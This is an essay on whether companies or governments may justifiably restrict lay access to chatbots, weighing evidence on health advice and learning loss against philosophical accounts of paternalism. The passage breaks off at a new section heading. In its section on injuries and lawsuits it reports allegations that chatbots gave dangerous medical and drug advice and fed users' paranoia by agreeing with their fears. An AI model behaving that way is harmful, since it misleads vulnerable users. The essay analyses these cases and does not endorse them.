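Suppose people who use a chatbot make the right decision 70% of the time. Someone who would otherwise have seen a doctor, and been right 90% of the time, does 20 percentage points worse with the chatbot. Someone who would otherwise have relied on their own judgement, and been right 45% of the time, does 25 points better. If *s* is the share of users who would otherwise have seen a doctor, the average change is 25 − 45*s* points, so users are better off on average if *s* is below about 56%. Withdrawing the chatbot would help the first kind of user and harm the second, who would still not have a doctor.

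The control group in Bean and colleagues' trial, most of whom used a search engine or a trusted health website, named more of the relevant conditions than the chatbot users did. People without a source that good might do better with a chatbot than without one, but the trial can't show whether they would.

Many people also use a chatbot before seeing a doctor rather than instead of seeing one. A hospital doctor writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a patient whose chatbot made a dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The advice was poor, but the chatbot had prompted the patient to look at the result and raise it with the doctor, who could correct the mistake. The same advice could have done much more harm to someone with no appointment.

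### Injuries and lawsuits

The best-documented injury is a case of bromide poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide because he worried about salt's harms. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he bought the bromide online and, after three months, went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He had asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. His doctors could not verify what it had replied, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*.

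The diagnosis is good evidence that bromide poisoned him, but only his own account connects the poisoning to ChatGPT. If that account is right, no answer would have been much better for him than a wrong one, since he would presumably have gone on eating salt. One case can show that such an injury is possible, but not how often chatbots cause one.

CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o told him his recurring dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure were not yet serious, and that he should stay at home in his recliner until he had had at least eight to ten more episodes. A couple of weeks later, on 13 July 2025, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs.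 According to the brokerage Webull, his suit says that doctors linked the clot to his immobility. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

These are one side's claims. Even if Winters describes the conversations accurately, a court would have to decide whether the advice caused the embolism and what he would have done without it. On the second question, Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* notes that, according to the lawsuit, people around him had urged him to go to hospital. If so, he had received better advice, and the chatbot helped him disregard it.

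Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a suit over the death of Samuel Nelson, a student. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT recommended a mixture of drugs to him on the day he overdosed. OpenAI answered that he had used an earlier version that is no longer available. That doesn't settle whether the company was at fault. But such cases are limited as evidence about current chatbots, because injuries often become public a year or more after the conversations that led to them, when most people are using a different model.

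American states have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while concealing risks, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under consumer protection laws. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others.

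Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the eight states coordinated their suits, share lawyers and used long identical passages, so the suits are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent findings. Many of the allegations also concern problems other than users trusting wrong answers. For example, a chatbot can feed a person's paranoia by agreeing with their fears, without making any factual claim they could have checked.

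OpenAI replied to the lawsuit that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) adds that all the incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

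Known cases are a poor guide to the rate of injury. According to Webull, OpenAI says that about 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed each day, there would be 14,600 injuries a year. Most would probably never reach a court or a medical journal, because the patient might not mention the chatbot, or might not realise that its advice was to blame. People who went to hospital in time because of a chatbot's advice have even less reason to make their cases public, so counting lawsuits is no way to tell whether chatbots injure more people than they save.

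### Measured benefits

Some of the clearest evidence of benefit comes from experiments that Shaw and Nave designed to study errors. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, but in four of the five conditions, people with access to it still scored higher on average than people without it.

| Condition | Without AI | With access to a chatbot wrong about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% |
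| Second experiment, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The gains are small, and in the second and third experiments each person attempted only one puzzle without AI, so any single gap could be partly due to chance. But the chatbot was exceptionally inaccurate. If people used a mostly accurate one in the same way, the gains would be several times larger.

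Lay users have benefited from chatbots outside puzzles too. In the experiments described earlier, chatbots reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and helped them judge whether news items were real. However, none of the health trials showed that lay users make better medical decisions with a chatbot than with their usual sources, or that access makes their health worse.

### Who gains and who loses

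On average, the people who know least about a question have the most to gain from a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time. If they accept everything it says, someone who would have been right 30% of the time alone gains 60 percentage points in accuracy, while someone who would have been right 95% of the time loses five.

This counts against restricting access on the grounds that users don't know the subject. But the advantage disappears if an ignorant person would otherwise have done nothing and the mistake is harmful, as in the bromide case. Knowledgeable people also don't accept everything a chatbot says. The quiz teams described earlier almost never gave up a right answer after AI help, so they could gain from corrections while keeping most of what they knew.

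Among people with access to the same chatbot, those who trusted AI more did worse when it was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust raised the odds of consulting the chatbot by 64% and cut the odds of solving a puzzle by almost two-thirds when the chatbot was wrong. An equal increase in fluid intelligence roughly doubled the odds of solving such a puzzle, though people with higher scores would do better on puzzles anyway. In the second experiment, participants who opened the chat no more than once did about as well as people without AI.

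Income probably matters because people who can't afford a doctor, lawyer or tutor have more to gain from a free chatbot. But they may also find it harder to recover from a mistake about a debt or a tenancy. The experiments described here provide almost no evidence on which effect is larger.

Evidence on age is also limited. Yarza Navarro-Schär points out that older people tend to need more health information and often struggle to get care, which gives them more reason to ask a chatbot, but says researchers don't yet know how the tendency to trust chatbots too much or too little varies with age.

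### Effects on learning

A chatbot can also harm users more slowly, even when all its answers are right. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform used in American schools and colleges. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving points on a screen. They expected ChatGPT to change the time students spent on word problems more than the time spent on graph problems.

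Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 26.9% in college, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. Fifth-graders, who are about ten, showed no detectable change. On placement tests, college-level students also came to spend less time on word problems, but only when unsupervised. If they had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

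The researchers then looked at what students remembered, using 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised tests. The odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would have had a 70% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 64% chance. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students could use AI.

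The evidence on memory is less certain than the evidence on study time. The margin of error for the fall in recall runs from 2% to 44%. Nobody recorded which students used AI. The study times and test answers come from separate datasets, so the researchers had to infer that less study caused the weaker recall. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS.

A randomised experiment supports the same explanation. Rismanchian and colleagues report that Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Access raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. A researcher who had measured only the practice scores would have concluded that access helped.

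Being better at telling right answers from wrong ones would not prevent this loss, since the students may have copied correct answers. The break-even calculation also omits the loss, because it counts only answers given while the chatbot is available. How much the loss matters depends on whether people will later need the skill without help. It affects a student who faces an exam or a later course that builds on this one, but not someone looking up a visa rule.

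## Kinds of paternalism, and whether a misinformed choice is voluntary

Even if access to chatbots leaves some people worse off, that alone doesn't justify taking it away for their own good. Few governments forbid mountaineering, which also harms some people. Philosophers disagree about when such interference is justified, and much of their disagreement is about how well people understood the risk they chose.

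### What makes an interference paternalistic

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another if

1. the act interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
2. the other has not consented to it, and
3. the first party does it only because they believe it will benefit the other.

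Each condition rules out some things that people call paternalistic. A warning under a chatbot's answer fails the first condition, because the user can still read the answer and act on it. Dworkin makes the same point about warnings on cigarette packets. Most measures that researchers have tried, such as sources, confidence labels and reminders, are therefore not paternalistic. A setting that lets people block medical answers for themselves fails the second condition. A company that blocks questions about drug doses because it fears lawsuits fails the third, although its users lose the same answers whatever its motive. Dworkin admits that "only because" may be too strict, since people often act for several reasons.

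It is unclear whether a company that limits its own product meets the first condition. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. A company that declines to offer medical answers may be in a similar position, since its users have no right to the product and can try another. A government that forbids every company to offer such answers clearly does interfere with liberty. Objections to paternalism are therefore stronger against laws than against one company's design choices, at least while users have other options.

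Soft paternalists would interfere only when a choice is not voluntary enough, or to find out whether it is. Hard paternalists would sometimes also override an informed and voluntary choice. Conly (2013) points out in *Against Autonomy* that some writers instead use "soft" and "hard" to describe the method of interference. In that sense a tax on cigarettes is soft and a ban is hard, even if both apply to smokers who know the dangers.

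Dworkin also separates interference with people's means from interference with their ends. Someone who jumps from a window expecting to float down is mistaken about a fact, but restraining someone who jumps because he values spontaneity rejects his values. Most worries about wrong answers concern means. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash wants to get better, and bad advice defeats that purpose. Stopping adults from using a chatbot for company, on the ground that they ought to want human friends, would interfere with their ends and would need a different defence.

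Finally, Dworkin calls paternalism pure when a rule restricts the people it protects, as a ban on swimming without a lifeguard does, and impure when it restricts somebody else. A ban on making cigarettes is impure because it restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Nearly all proposals to restrict chatbots are also impure, because they would restrict the company to protect its users.

On John Stuart Mill's view in *On Liberty* (1859), such a rule takes freedom from users. He argued that a law making an article hard to obtain is objectionable because it infringes the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. But he also thought that alcohol sellers' interest in encouraging drunkenness was "a real evil" and justified restrictions on them that would otherwise be wrong. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot more has a comparable interest, so Mill's principles could support rules on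 how it advertises the chatbot's reliability, even if they count against a ban.

### Restrictions that protect other people

Refusing to help someone break into a hospital's computers is not paternalism, because the refusal protects the hospital and its patients rather than the user. The company doesn't have to show that the user is a poor judge of the chatbot's answers, and an attacker who judges them well is more dangerous than one who doesn't. Evidence that users rely too much on chatbots therefore doesn't support limits on help with cyberattacks, and the need to protect others from those attacks is no reason to limit health advice. People easily confuse the two cases because they call both kinds of answer "dangerous".

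Some information is useful to both attackers and defenders. Mill saw the same problem with poisons. He wrote that the state would be right to ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but people also need it for innocent purposes. He suggested that sellers record the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would make it harder for murderers to escape detection without stopping honest buyers from getting poison. A company could similarly ask security researchers to identify themselves before its chatbot helps them test a network.

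Mill accepted compulsory labels on poisons to protect buyers from accidents, since a buyer can't wish not to know that a substance is poisonous. He rejected requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because getting one would always be expensive and sometimes impossible. He therefore thought the state could demand more from buyers to protect other people than to protect the buyers themselves.

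### Mill's bridge

In Mill's best-known example, a man starts to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, they may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". Mill argued that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and that the man does not desire to fall into the river.

Mill permitted this only when the harm is certain. When there is only a danger of harm, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him cross. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think.

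The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, added that the rescuer may not know whether the man is aware of the danger and means to cross anyway. The rescuer is still right to stop him at first, because most people would not knowingly cross, but may hold him only long enough to find out whether the choice is really his. If the man has heard the warning and still wants to cross, the rescuer must let him go.

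A chatbot's answer differs from the bridge in both respects that Mill thought important. No particular answer is certain to do harm, and a chatbot can nearly always give a warning first. Read literally, the passage supports little beyond warnings.

But a warning may be less useful to a chatbot's user than to the man on the bridge. The bridge is unsafe for anyone who steps on it, so a warning gives him all the information he needs. A chatbot gives a few wrong answers among many right ones, and a general warning can alert users to that risk but can't help them identify which answers are wrong.

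### Three people with the same question

Feinberg imagined a patient, Mr Roe, who asks for a drug that his doctor, Dr Doe, says will harm him. In one version, Roe insists that the drug is harmless. Feinberg would let the state back the doctor, because Roe doesn't believe the drug is harmful and so isn't choosing to take a harmful drug. In another, Roe says he wants to be harmed. Feinberg considers this so unusual that he would let the state stop Roe unless he can convince an impartial panel that he is choosing freely.

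In the last version, Roe accepts the risk for the sake of the pleasure. Feinberg would generally let him take the drug, but not if it gave an hour of mild euphoria and then a painful death, since hardly anyone in their right mind would choose that. If the drug were as harmful as nicotine, Feinberg thought the state should keep reminding users of the danger and might tax the drug, but should not prohibit it. Mill was stricter about taxes, because he thought a tax meant only to make something harder to get differs from a ban only in degree.

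Suppose Ada, Ben and Clara each ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and each will act on the answer without checking it. Ada believes chatbots never make mistakes. Ben knows they do, but can't tell which answers are wrong. Clara also knows they make mistakes, and would rather have a quick answer that might be wrong than wait for a pharmacist.

Ada resembles the Roe who insists the drug is harmless. A soft paternalist may stop her, but only until she understands that the chatbot could be wrong. If she hears this and refuses to believe it, Feinberg's view of Roe suggests she still isn't taking the risk voluntarily. People like Ada seem rare, though, at least among the fairly well-informed users Ryser and colleagues surveyed.

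Clara resembles the Roe who accepts the risk. For Feinberg, whether a risk is reasonable depends on how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to achieve their goal, how much that goal matters to them, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. Outsiders can assess most of these, but how much the goal matters is for the person to decide. If Clara were asking about a film, few people would question her preference for speed. With medicines, the harm could be serious and a pharmacist could give a safer answer, so a soft paternalist might want to make sure she understands this. If she does, only a hard paternalist would stop her.

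Ben most resembles the people in the experiments, and none of Feinberg's three conversations quite fits him. He doesn't know whether this answer is wrong, but nobody who takes a risk knows how it will turn out. A patient who agrees to an operation that kills one person in 100 doesn't know whether it will kill him, and his consent is still valid. If knowing the risk is enough to make the patient's consent valid, it should be enough for Ben.

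However, Ben may overestimate his ability to notice wrong answers. He will then underestimate the risk even if he knows exactly how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose it gives ten wrong answers in 100 and he thinks he would catch nine of them. He expects to be misled once, but if he catches only two, he will be misled eight times.

This mistake may be common, since many people in the same survey counted on invented answers looking wrong. But someone could correct it by telling Ben how rarely people like him notice errors. If he knows that and asks anyway, he is in much the same position as the patient.

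### The argument from voluntariness

Supporters of restriction can use cases like Ada's to argue that they would not be overriding anybody's will.

1. A choice that rests on ignorance of a material fact, one that would matter to the decision, is not fully voluntary.
2. Lay users rely too much on chatbots because they are ignorant of such facts.
3. Interfering with a choice that is not fully voluntary does not override the person's will.

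Therefore restricting access to prevent overreliance does not override users' will.

Feinberg supports the first premise with the example of someone who mistakes arsenic for salt and sprinkles it on scrambled eggs. That person has not chosen to eat arsenic. But people constantly rely on others without knowing when those others are wrong. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines, and most people can't tell whether their solicitor has given them good advice. If this kind of ignorance made choices involuntary, hardly any choice would be voluntary, and the state could interfere almost anywhere.

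A soft paternalist can reply that voluntariness is a matter of degree. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, by Arneson, explains that Feinberg came to ask only whether a choice is "voluntary enough", a standard that rises with the size and permanence of the possible harm. Not knowing how often a chatbot is wrong may therefore matter when users ask about doses, though it hardly matters when they ask about film dates. Passengers also have reason to believe that qualified people have inspected the engines, while someone using a general chatbot may have no such assurance about its answers. This is a good reply, but it limits the argument to questions on which a wrong answer could do serious harm.

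Some philosophers would reject the argument even then. Arneson observes that a nation's right to govern itself includes the right to base its policies on delusions, and that a person might claim the same right. He doesn't defend this view, but thinks Feinberg dismissed it too quickly. Similarly, Dworkin suggests that when someone chooses a medicine based on inaccurate information and isn't cured, the inaccuracy may have made the choice less voluntary but no less autonomous. If he is right, interference could still fail to respect the person's autonomy.

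One objection to the second premise is that most users already know that chatbots make mistakes, and that knowing the general risk is enough. Overreliance also has causes other than ignorance. The effect of payment in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments suggests that people sometimes don't bother to use what they know, and they can make that choice while fully understanding the risk.

Conly would reply that "informed" is also a matter of degree. Motorcyclists who ride without helmets may only "sort of know" that it is dangerous, because they don't grasp how likely an injury is or imagine what life would be like after one. The same may be true of people who have repeatedly read that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

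If this reply counts only people who vividly appreciate a danger as informed, soft paternalists could override almost any risky choice, and their view would hardly differ from hard paternalism. Conly accepts that there is no clear line between informed and uninformed choices, and concludes that people should stop looking for one. Soft paternalists need at least a rough line. They could count users as informed if they know roughly how often the chatbot is wrong about the kind of question they are asking, and how often people like them fail to notice the errors. Ordinary use gives people little chance to learn either figure, so the second premise is more plausible on this standard than surveys of general awareness suggest.

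The third premise is the weakest when the proposed interference is restricting access. Users want right answers and not wrong ones, but a restriction blocks both. If a chatbot answers 95 of 100 questions about medicines correctly, blocking all 100 answers prevents five wrong ones but also takes away 95 right ones. Turning the man back from the bridge takes away nothing he could have had, because the bridge would not have carried him across. Nobody can block only the wrong answers, since a company that knew which ones they were could correct them instead.

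A supporter could answer that the test is whether people would still ask if they knew the risk. If a mistake could kill and a pharmacist is nearby, perhaps nearly everyone would choose not to ask a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time. Blocking the question would then give most people what they would have chosen. But some informed people would still ask, including those with no pharmacist nearby, and the restriction would override their choice.

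Feinberg had a way of dealing with such people, which Arneson discusses using the example of a law requiring everyone who enters the woods in hunting season to wear bright red. The law protects people who would otherwise wear dull colours without thinking, and restricting those who would knowingly take the risk is only a by-product. A restriction on chatbots might likewise protect Ada, with Clara's loss as a by-product. But a red jacket costs little and its wearer can still walk in the woods, while Clara would lose the answer altogether. Mill similarly objected that limiting the number of beer-houses would inconvenience everyone because some people drink too much.

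Even if all three premises hold, soft paternalism supports interference only until the user understands the risk. For example, a chatbot could display its error rate for questions about medicines and ask users to confirm that they want to continue. Soft paternalism would support permanently withdrawing access only if users could not be made to understand the risk.

Most researchers who have tested warnings asked whether people rejected more wrong answers after seeing one. For a soft paternalist, though, a warning succeeds if people understand the risk, even if they go on to follow exactly the same answers. Kıyak and colleagues' test of ChatGPT's standard warning, for example, doesn't show whether it made the students' choices better informed. A warning fails by either standard if nobody reads it.

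### The case for overriding informed choices

Conly thinks philosophers value autonomy too highly. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, and limit how much debt people can run up. She argues that psychologists have shown that people often reason badly about how to reach their own goals, and that telling them so doesn't help enough. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults smoked despite decades of education, and probably most of them wished they didn't.

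She asks readers to imagine someone about to drink antifreeze in the belief that it is a sports drink. If he refuses to believe a warning, she would grab his arm, and she thinks it would be cruel to stand back out of respect for his judgement. In her view, many ordinary choices are like his because people make a mistake in their thinking, the harm is grave, and explaining the facts doesn't correct the mistake.

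Conly would use force to help people achieve their own aims. If Clara's preference for a quick answer is likely to defeat her aim of staying well, and stopping her would do less harm than it prevented, Conly would stop her even though Clara understands the risk. Conly's only test is whether an interference does more good than harm, including psychological and social harm.

Prescription medicines are her closest parallel to health advice. People can't buy many drugs without seeing a doctor, even if they have read a lot about their symptoms, because they can't properly understand what they have read. But prescription rules restrict the drug and leave people free to read about it. Someone who gets bad advice about a prescription drug still has to persuade a doctor to prescribe it, so the rule already prevents some of the harm that restricting chatbots would aim to prevent, though it didn't protect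 the man who bought sodium bromide online.

A general ban would fail Conly's test for now, because nobody has shown that access to chatbots leaves lay users worse off on balance. A narrow restriction on an unusually dangerous kind of answer might pass. Even someone who denies that people have a right to make their own mistakes has to show that a restriction would prevent more harm than it caused.

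Arneson adds an argument from fairness. People differ in how well they choose, often through no fault of their own. Those who choose badly tend to have worse lives, and paternalistic laws help them most. Opposition to paternalism therefore looks to him like "an ideology of the good choosers", who give up other people's protection to keep a freedom that mainly benefits themselves.

This argument is difficult to apply to chatbots. The people who trust chatbots most might benefit most from a restriction, but those who know little about a subject and can't afford professional advice could also lose the most. If they are often the same people, a restriction could harm those whom Arneson most wants to help.

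### Objections that remain when a restriction would help

Part of Mill's argument is that a person's voluntary choice of a thing is evidence that it is desirable to them, or at least endurable. This reasoning is weaker for people who are misinformed. Ada's use of a chatbot shows that she wants correct answers, but not that she is willing to risk wrong ones. Clara's use does show that she is willing to take that risk.

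Mill also argued that a person's way of living is best because it is that person's own. If he is right, being free to decide is part of a good life as well as a way of getting one. Dworkin points out that whether a restriction makes someone better off then becomes partly a moral question. A trial could show that people who lost access to a chatbot made fewer medical mistakes, but it could not show whether this was worth the loss of control over their own decisions.

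In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Turner (2024) explains the political philosopher Jonathan Quong's objection to paternalism. People who interfere with an adult for that adult's own good usually do so because they think the adult cannot pursue their own interests effectively. Quong argues that treating adults this way denies their status as free and equal citizens. He calls paternalism "presumptively wrong", which leaves open that a strong enough reason could justify it.

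Turner replies that acting on a well-founded judgement about people's abilities can't be wrong merely because the judgement is unflattering. He also thinks the state may give less offence than a friend would, because a general law singles nobody out, provided policymakers don't regard themselves as better than the people they govern. Conly similarly argues that everyone reasons badly in some situations, so paternalistic laws don't place one group above another.

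There are two judgements to consider about chatbot users. The first is that most people can't spot a false statement about how two drugs interact. This is no insult, since most people aren't pharmacists, and a pharmacist with a question about tenancy law is in the same position. The second is that people who know they can't spot such errors are still unfit to decide whether to ask a chatbot, which is closer to an insult. The experiments provide a good deal of evidence for the first judgement but very little for the second, because researchers seldom told people how likely they were to miss an error and then let them choose whether to consult the chatbot.

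Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has a theory that doesn't depend on either judgement. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), a summary of his paper, competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control how others may use their bodies or property. Others violate this right when they try to benefit such people without adequately consulting their will. In *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, a talk on an earlier version of the paper, Parry (2024) also said that once people have rejected a benefit, others may not use that benefit to justify their actions.

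A neighbour who repaints someone's fence against the owner's wishes wrongs the owner, even if the fence looks better. In Parry's view, a government that withdraws health answers after Clara has said she wants them wrongs her in a similar way, even if she makes fewer mistakes as a result. This objection doesn't depend on users judging answers well, so evidence that they judge badly can't refute it. The theory's implications for Ada are less clear, because she doesn't know there is a risk and so has rejected nothing. Somebody would first have to tell her about the risk and ask what she wants. If she then agreed to a block on medical answers, the block wouldn't be paternalistic by Dworkin's definition.

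Arneson's objection to absolute rights would also apply to Parry's right if that right allowed no exceptions. A seat belt law and a religious government that dictates nearly every choice in life are both paternalistic, but the seat belt law takes away far less freedom. The harm prevented also varies enormously. Arneson thinks it is fanatical to insist on the right when the harm is very great and the interference very slight. A chatbot that makes people read an emergency number before it answers a question about chest pain interferes very little. One that refuses all health questions interferes a great deal and needs a much stronger justification.

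### Preventing accidents and supporting decisions

Kevin Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, defends a view of technology companies that resembles John Stuart Mill's view of the state. Guardrails are restrictions that developers build into a product to prevent misuse. He argues that developers should use them only to prevent accidental misuse or to stop people from violating others' rights, so long as the restriction is proportionate. He accepts that people will sometimes use technology in ways that others disapprove of, but thinks liberty is worth it.

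Whether his view permits a restriction on medical answers depends on whether overreliance is accidental misuse. Ada overrelies by accident because she doesn't know she is taking a risk, whereas Clara takes the risk deliberately. Ben's overreliance is accidental if he wrongly expects to notice errors, but not if he knows he probably won't. A guardrail against accidents could therefore interrupt all three and then let them continue, like the confirmation prompt before a computer deletes a file. A guardrail that never let them continue would prevent Clara's deliberate choice as well as Ada's accident.

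Chatbots may also help people make decisions that are more fully their own. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) argue in *Empowering Patient Autonomy* that people can rely on help and still decide autonomously. Someone buying a house looks at property websites, asks relatives who have bought one and pays for legal advice, and nobody thinks this makes the decision less theirs. The researchers call such help "scaffolding" and argue that it is part of autonomy itself. If so, taking a chatbot away could reduce a person's autonomy by removing something they use to think.

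They propose a chatbot to help patients decide whether to consent to treatment. A doctor first discusses the patient's goals. The patient then questions the chatbot at home for as long as they like, including about things they might think too trivial to raise with a doctor. The chatbot sends the doctor a report of the patient's concerns and apparent misunderstandings, and the doctor discusses these with the patient before asking for consent.

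This is much more controlled than the way most people use chatbots for health questions. Allen and colleagues require clinical experts to validate the information, independent auditors to look for bias, and companies to disclose their commercial interests. They recognise that patients may defer uncritically to a chatbot, and that its questions may steer them towards certain values. Their proposal supports keeping a carefully supervised chatbot available to patients, but it does not show that an unsupervised one makes people more autonomous.

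*Accountability for large language models in health care* warns that a chatbot can steer patients through its confident tone, its orderly presentation, and its choice of what to put first and what to leave out. Patients may be unable to tell whether they trust an answer because it is accurate or because it sounds authoritative. Allen and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that doctors also have to present information in some order, and that a chatbot's tendencies are easier to audit than a doctor's.

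They would judge the help by its effect on the patient's decision. They suggest checking whether the choice fits the patient's values, whether it stays the same when the patient reconsiders it, whether the patient can explain it, and whether the patient understands the main facts. A patient who has believed a falsehood stated confidently could pass every check except the last, which only someone who knows the facts can carry out. In their scheme the doctor does this, but a person who asks an ordinary chatbot at home usually has nobody to do it.

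## Whether companies and governments can choose better than users

A company or a government could check a chatbot before anyone uses it at home, and restrict it where it often makes mistakes. The sixth premise of the argument is that those who impose the restriction would judge better than users. Evidence that users judge badly supports restriction only if this premise is true. *Expert Paternalism*, a law review article, distinguishes the question of whether experts can make better decisions than the people they protect from the question of whether they will act in the public interest.

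### What institutions can find out

Ordinary users seldom learn whether a chatbot's answer was right, so they can't work out how often it is wrong. An institution that asks a chatbot 3,000 questions with known answers can estimate its error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points if the true rate is 5%. It can also test the chatbot on each subject separately and repeat the tests whenever a new model comes out.

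An institution can also measure how often people miss errors. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, 77% of participants rejected bad advice about heartburn, but only 42% rejected bad advice about chest pain. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about heartburn 4% of the time and about chest pain 2% of the time. If everyone who doesn't reject bad advice follows it, the chatbot will mislead 0.9% of people who ask about heartburn and 1.2% of those who ask about chest pain. It misleads more people about chest pain despite making fewer errors, and those errors are more dangerous. An individual user couldn't discover this, but a company could with a few thousand test questions and a few hundred volunteers.

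Institutions can still draw the wrong conclusion from their tests. Bean and colleagues' trial showed that a chatbot can do well when researchers question it directly and much worse when ordinary people use it. Trials with real users are also slow, and the models Bean and colleagues tested were out of date by the time they published.

### The knowledge problem

Even a perfect test would measure only the chatbot and its average user. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people who know their own circumstances. *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2009) applies his argument to policies meant to correct people's mistakes. Policymakers would have to know what people really want, how large each bias is, what people already do to correct it, how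 biases interact, whether regulation would weaken people's own precautions, and how much all of this varies from person to person.

People's errors can vary widely. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, cite a study in which 29% of people gave too much weight to the present in decisions about money, while 37% gave too much to the future. A policy that pushed everyone to save more would help the first group but make the second group's mistake worse. People also differed more within demographic groups than between them, so policymakers couldn't easily use income or education to identify who needed help. Similarly, some chatbot users follow wrong answers, while others ignore right ones, as many of Bean and colleagues' participants did. A measure that makes everyone warier helps the first kind of user but harms the second.

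People's alternatives to a chatbot also vary, and a regulator can know the chatbot's error rate but not which alternatives each user has. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, following it does more good than harm on average as long as a wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone who lives next to a pharmacy gains only a few minutes from a right answer about a medicine, so a wrong one could easily do 200 times as much harm. Someone in pain at midnight, with nobody to ask, may gain so much from a right answer that a wrong one does only ten times as much harm. The first person is better off going to the pharmacy and the second is better off asking the chatbot, although its error rate is the same for both.

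Restrictions can also change people's behaviour in ways that undo the benefit. Rizzo and Whitman report that there is no reliable evidence that drinking fewer sugary drinks leads to weight loss, perhaps because people make up the calories elsewhere. Someone whose chatbot refuses a medical question might similarly turn to a worse source. Rizzo and Whitman also cite evidence that people control themselves less when someone else controls them. If the same is true of chatbot users, those who believe a company has removed the dangerous answers might check the remaining ones less carefully.

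The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies that policymakers can study what people choose when they are well informed and free of bias, instead of guessing what people want. According to a Cato Institute article, this approach is based on what choosers know and prefer under good conditions, not on what planners prefer. Rizzo and Whitman object that informed people often differ from uninformed people in other ways. For example, people who understand pensions tend to earn more, so their decision to save may not suit someone on a low income.

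With chatbots, a randomised experiment could avoid that objection. Researchers could tell a random half of participants how often the chatbot is wrong about medicines and how often people like them miss the errors, then see who still asks the chatbot. If 70% of the informed group chose a pharmacist instead, that would be good evidence that most people don't want to take the risk. But it would also show that information is enough to change their minds, and a ban would override the other 30%. The result would support a ban only if companies couldn't inform people as effectively outside the experiment.

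The knowledge problem is less serious for chatbots than for food or savings in one respect. Regulators may not know how much someone values a fizzy drink, but they can safely assume that someone who asks about a dose wants the right one. They don't know how much the person needs the answer or where else they could get it. Publishing error rates by subject would combine the institution's knowledge of those rates with users' knowledge of their own needs and alternatives, whereas a ban would use only the institution's knowledge. Rizzo and Whitman argue that the more coercive a policy is, the more its makers need to know to justify it.

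### Withholding information to improve beliefs

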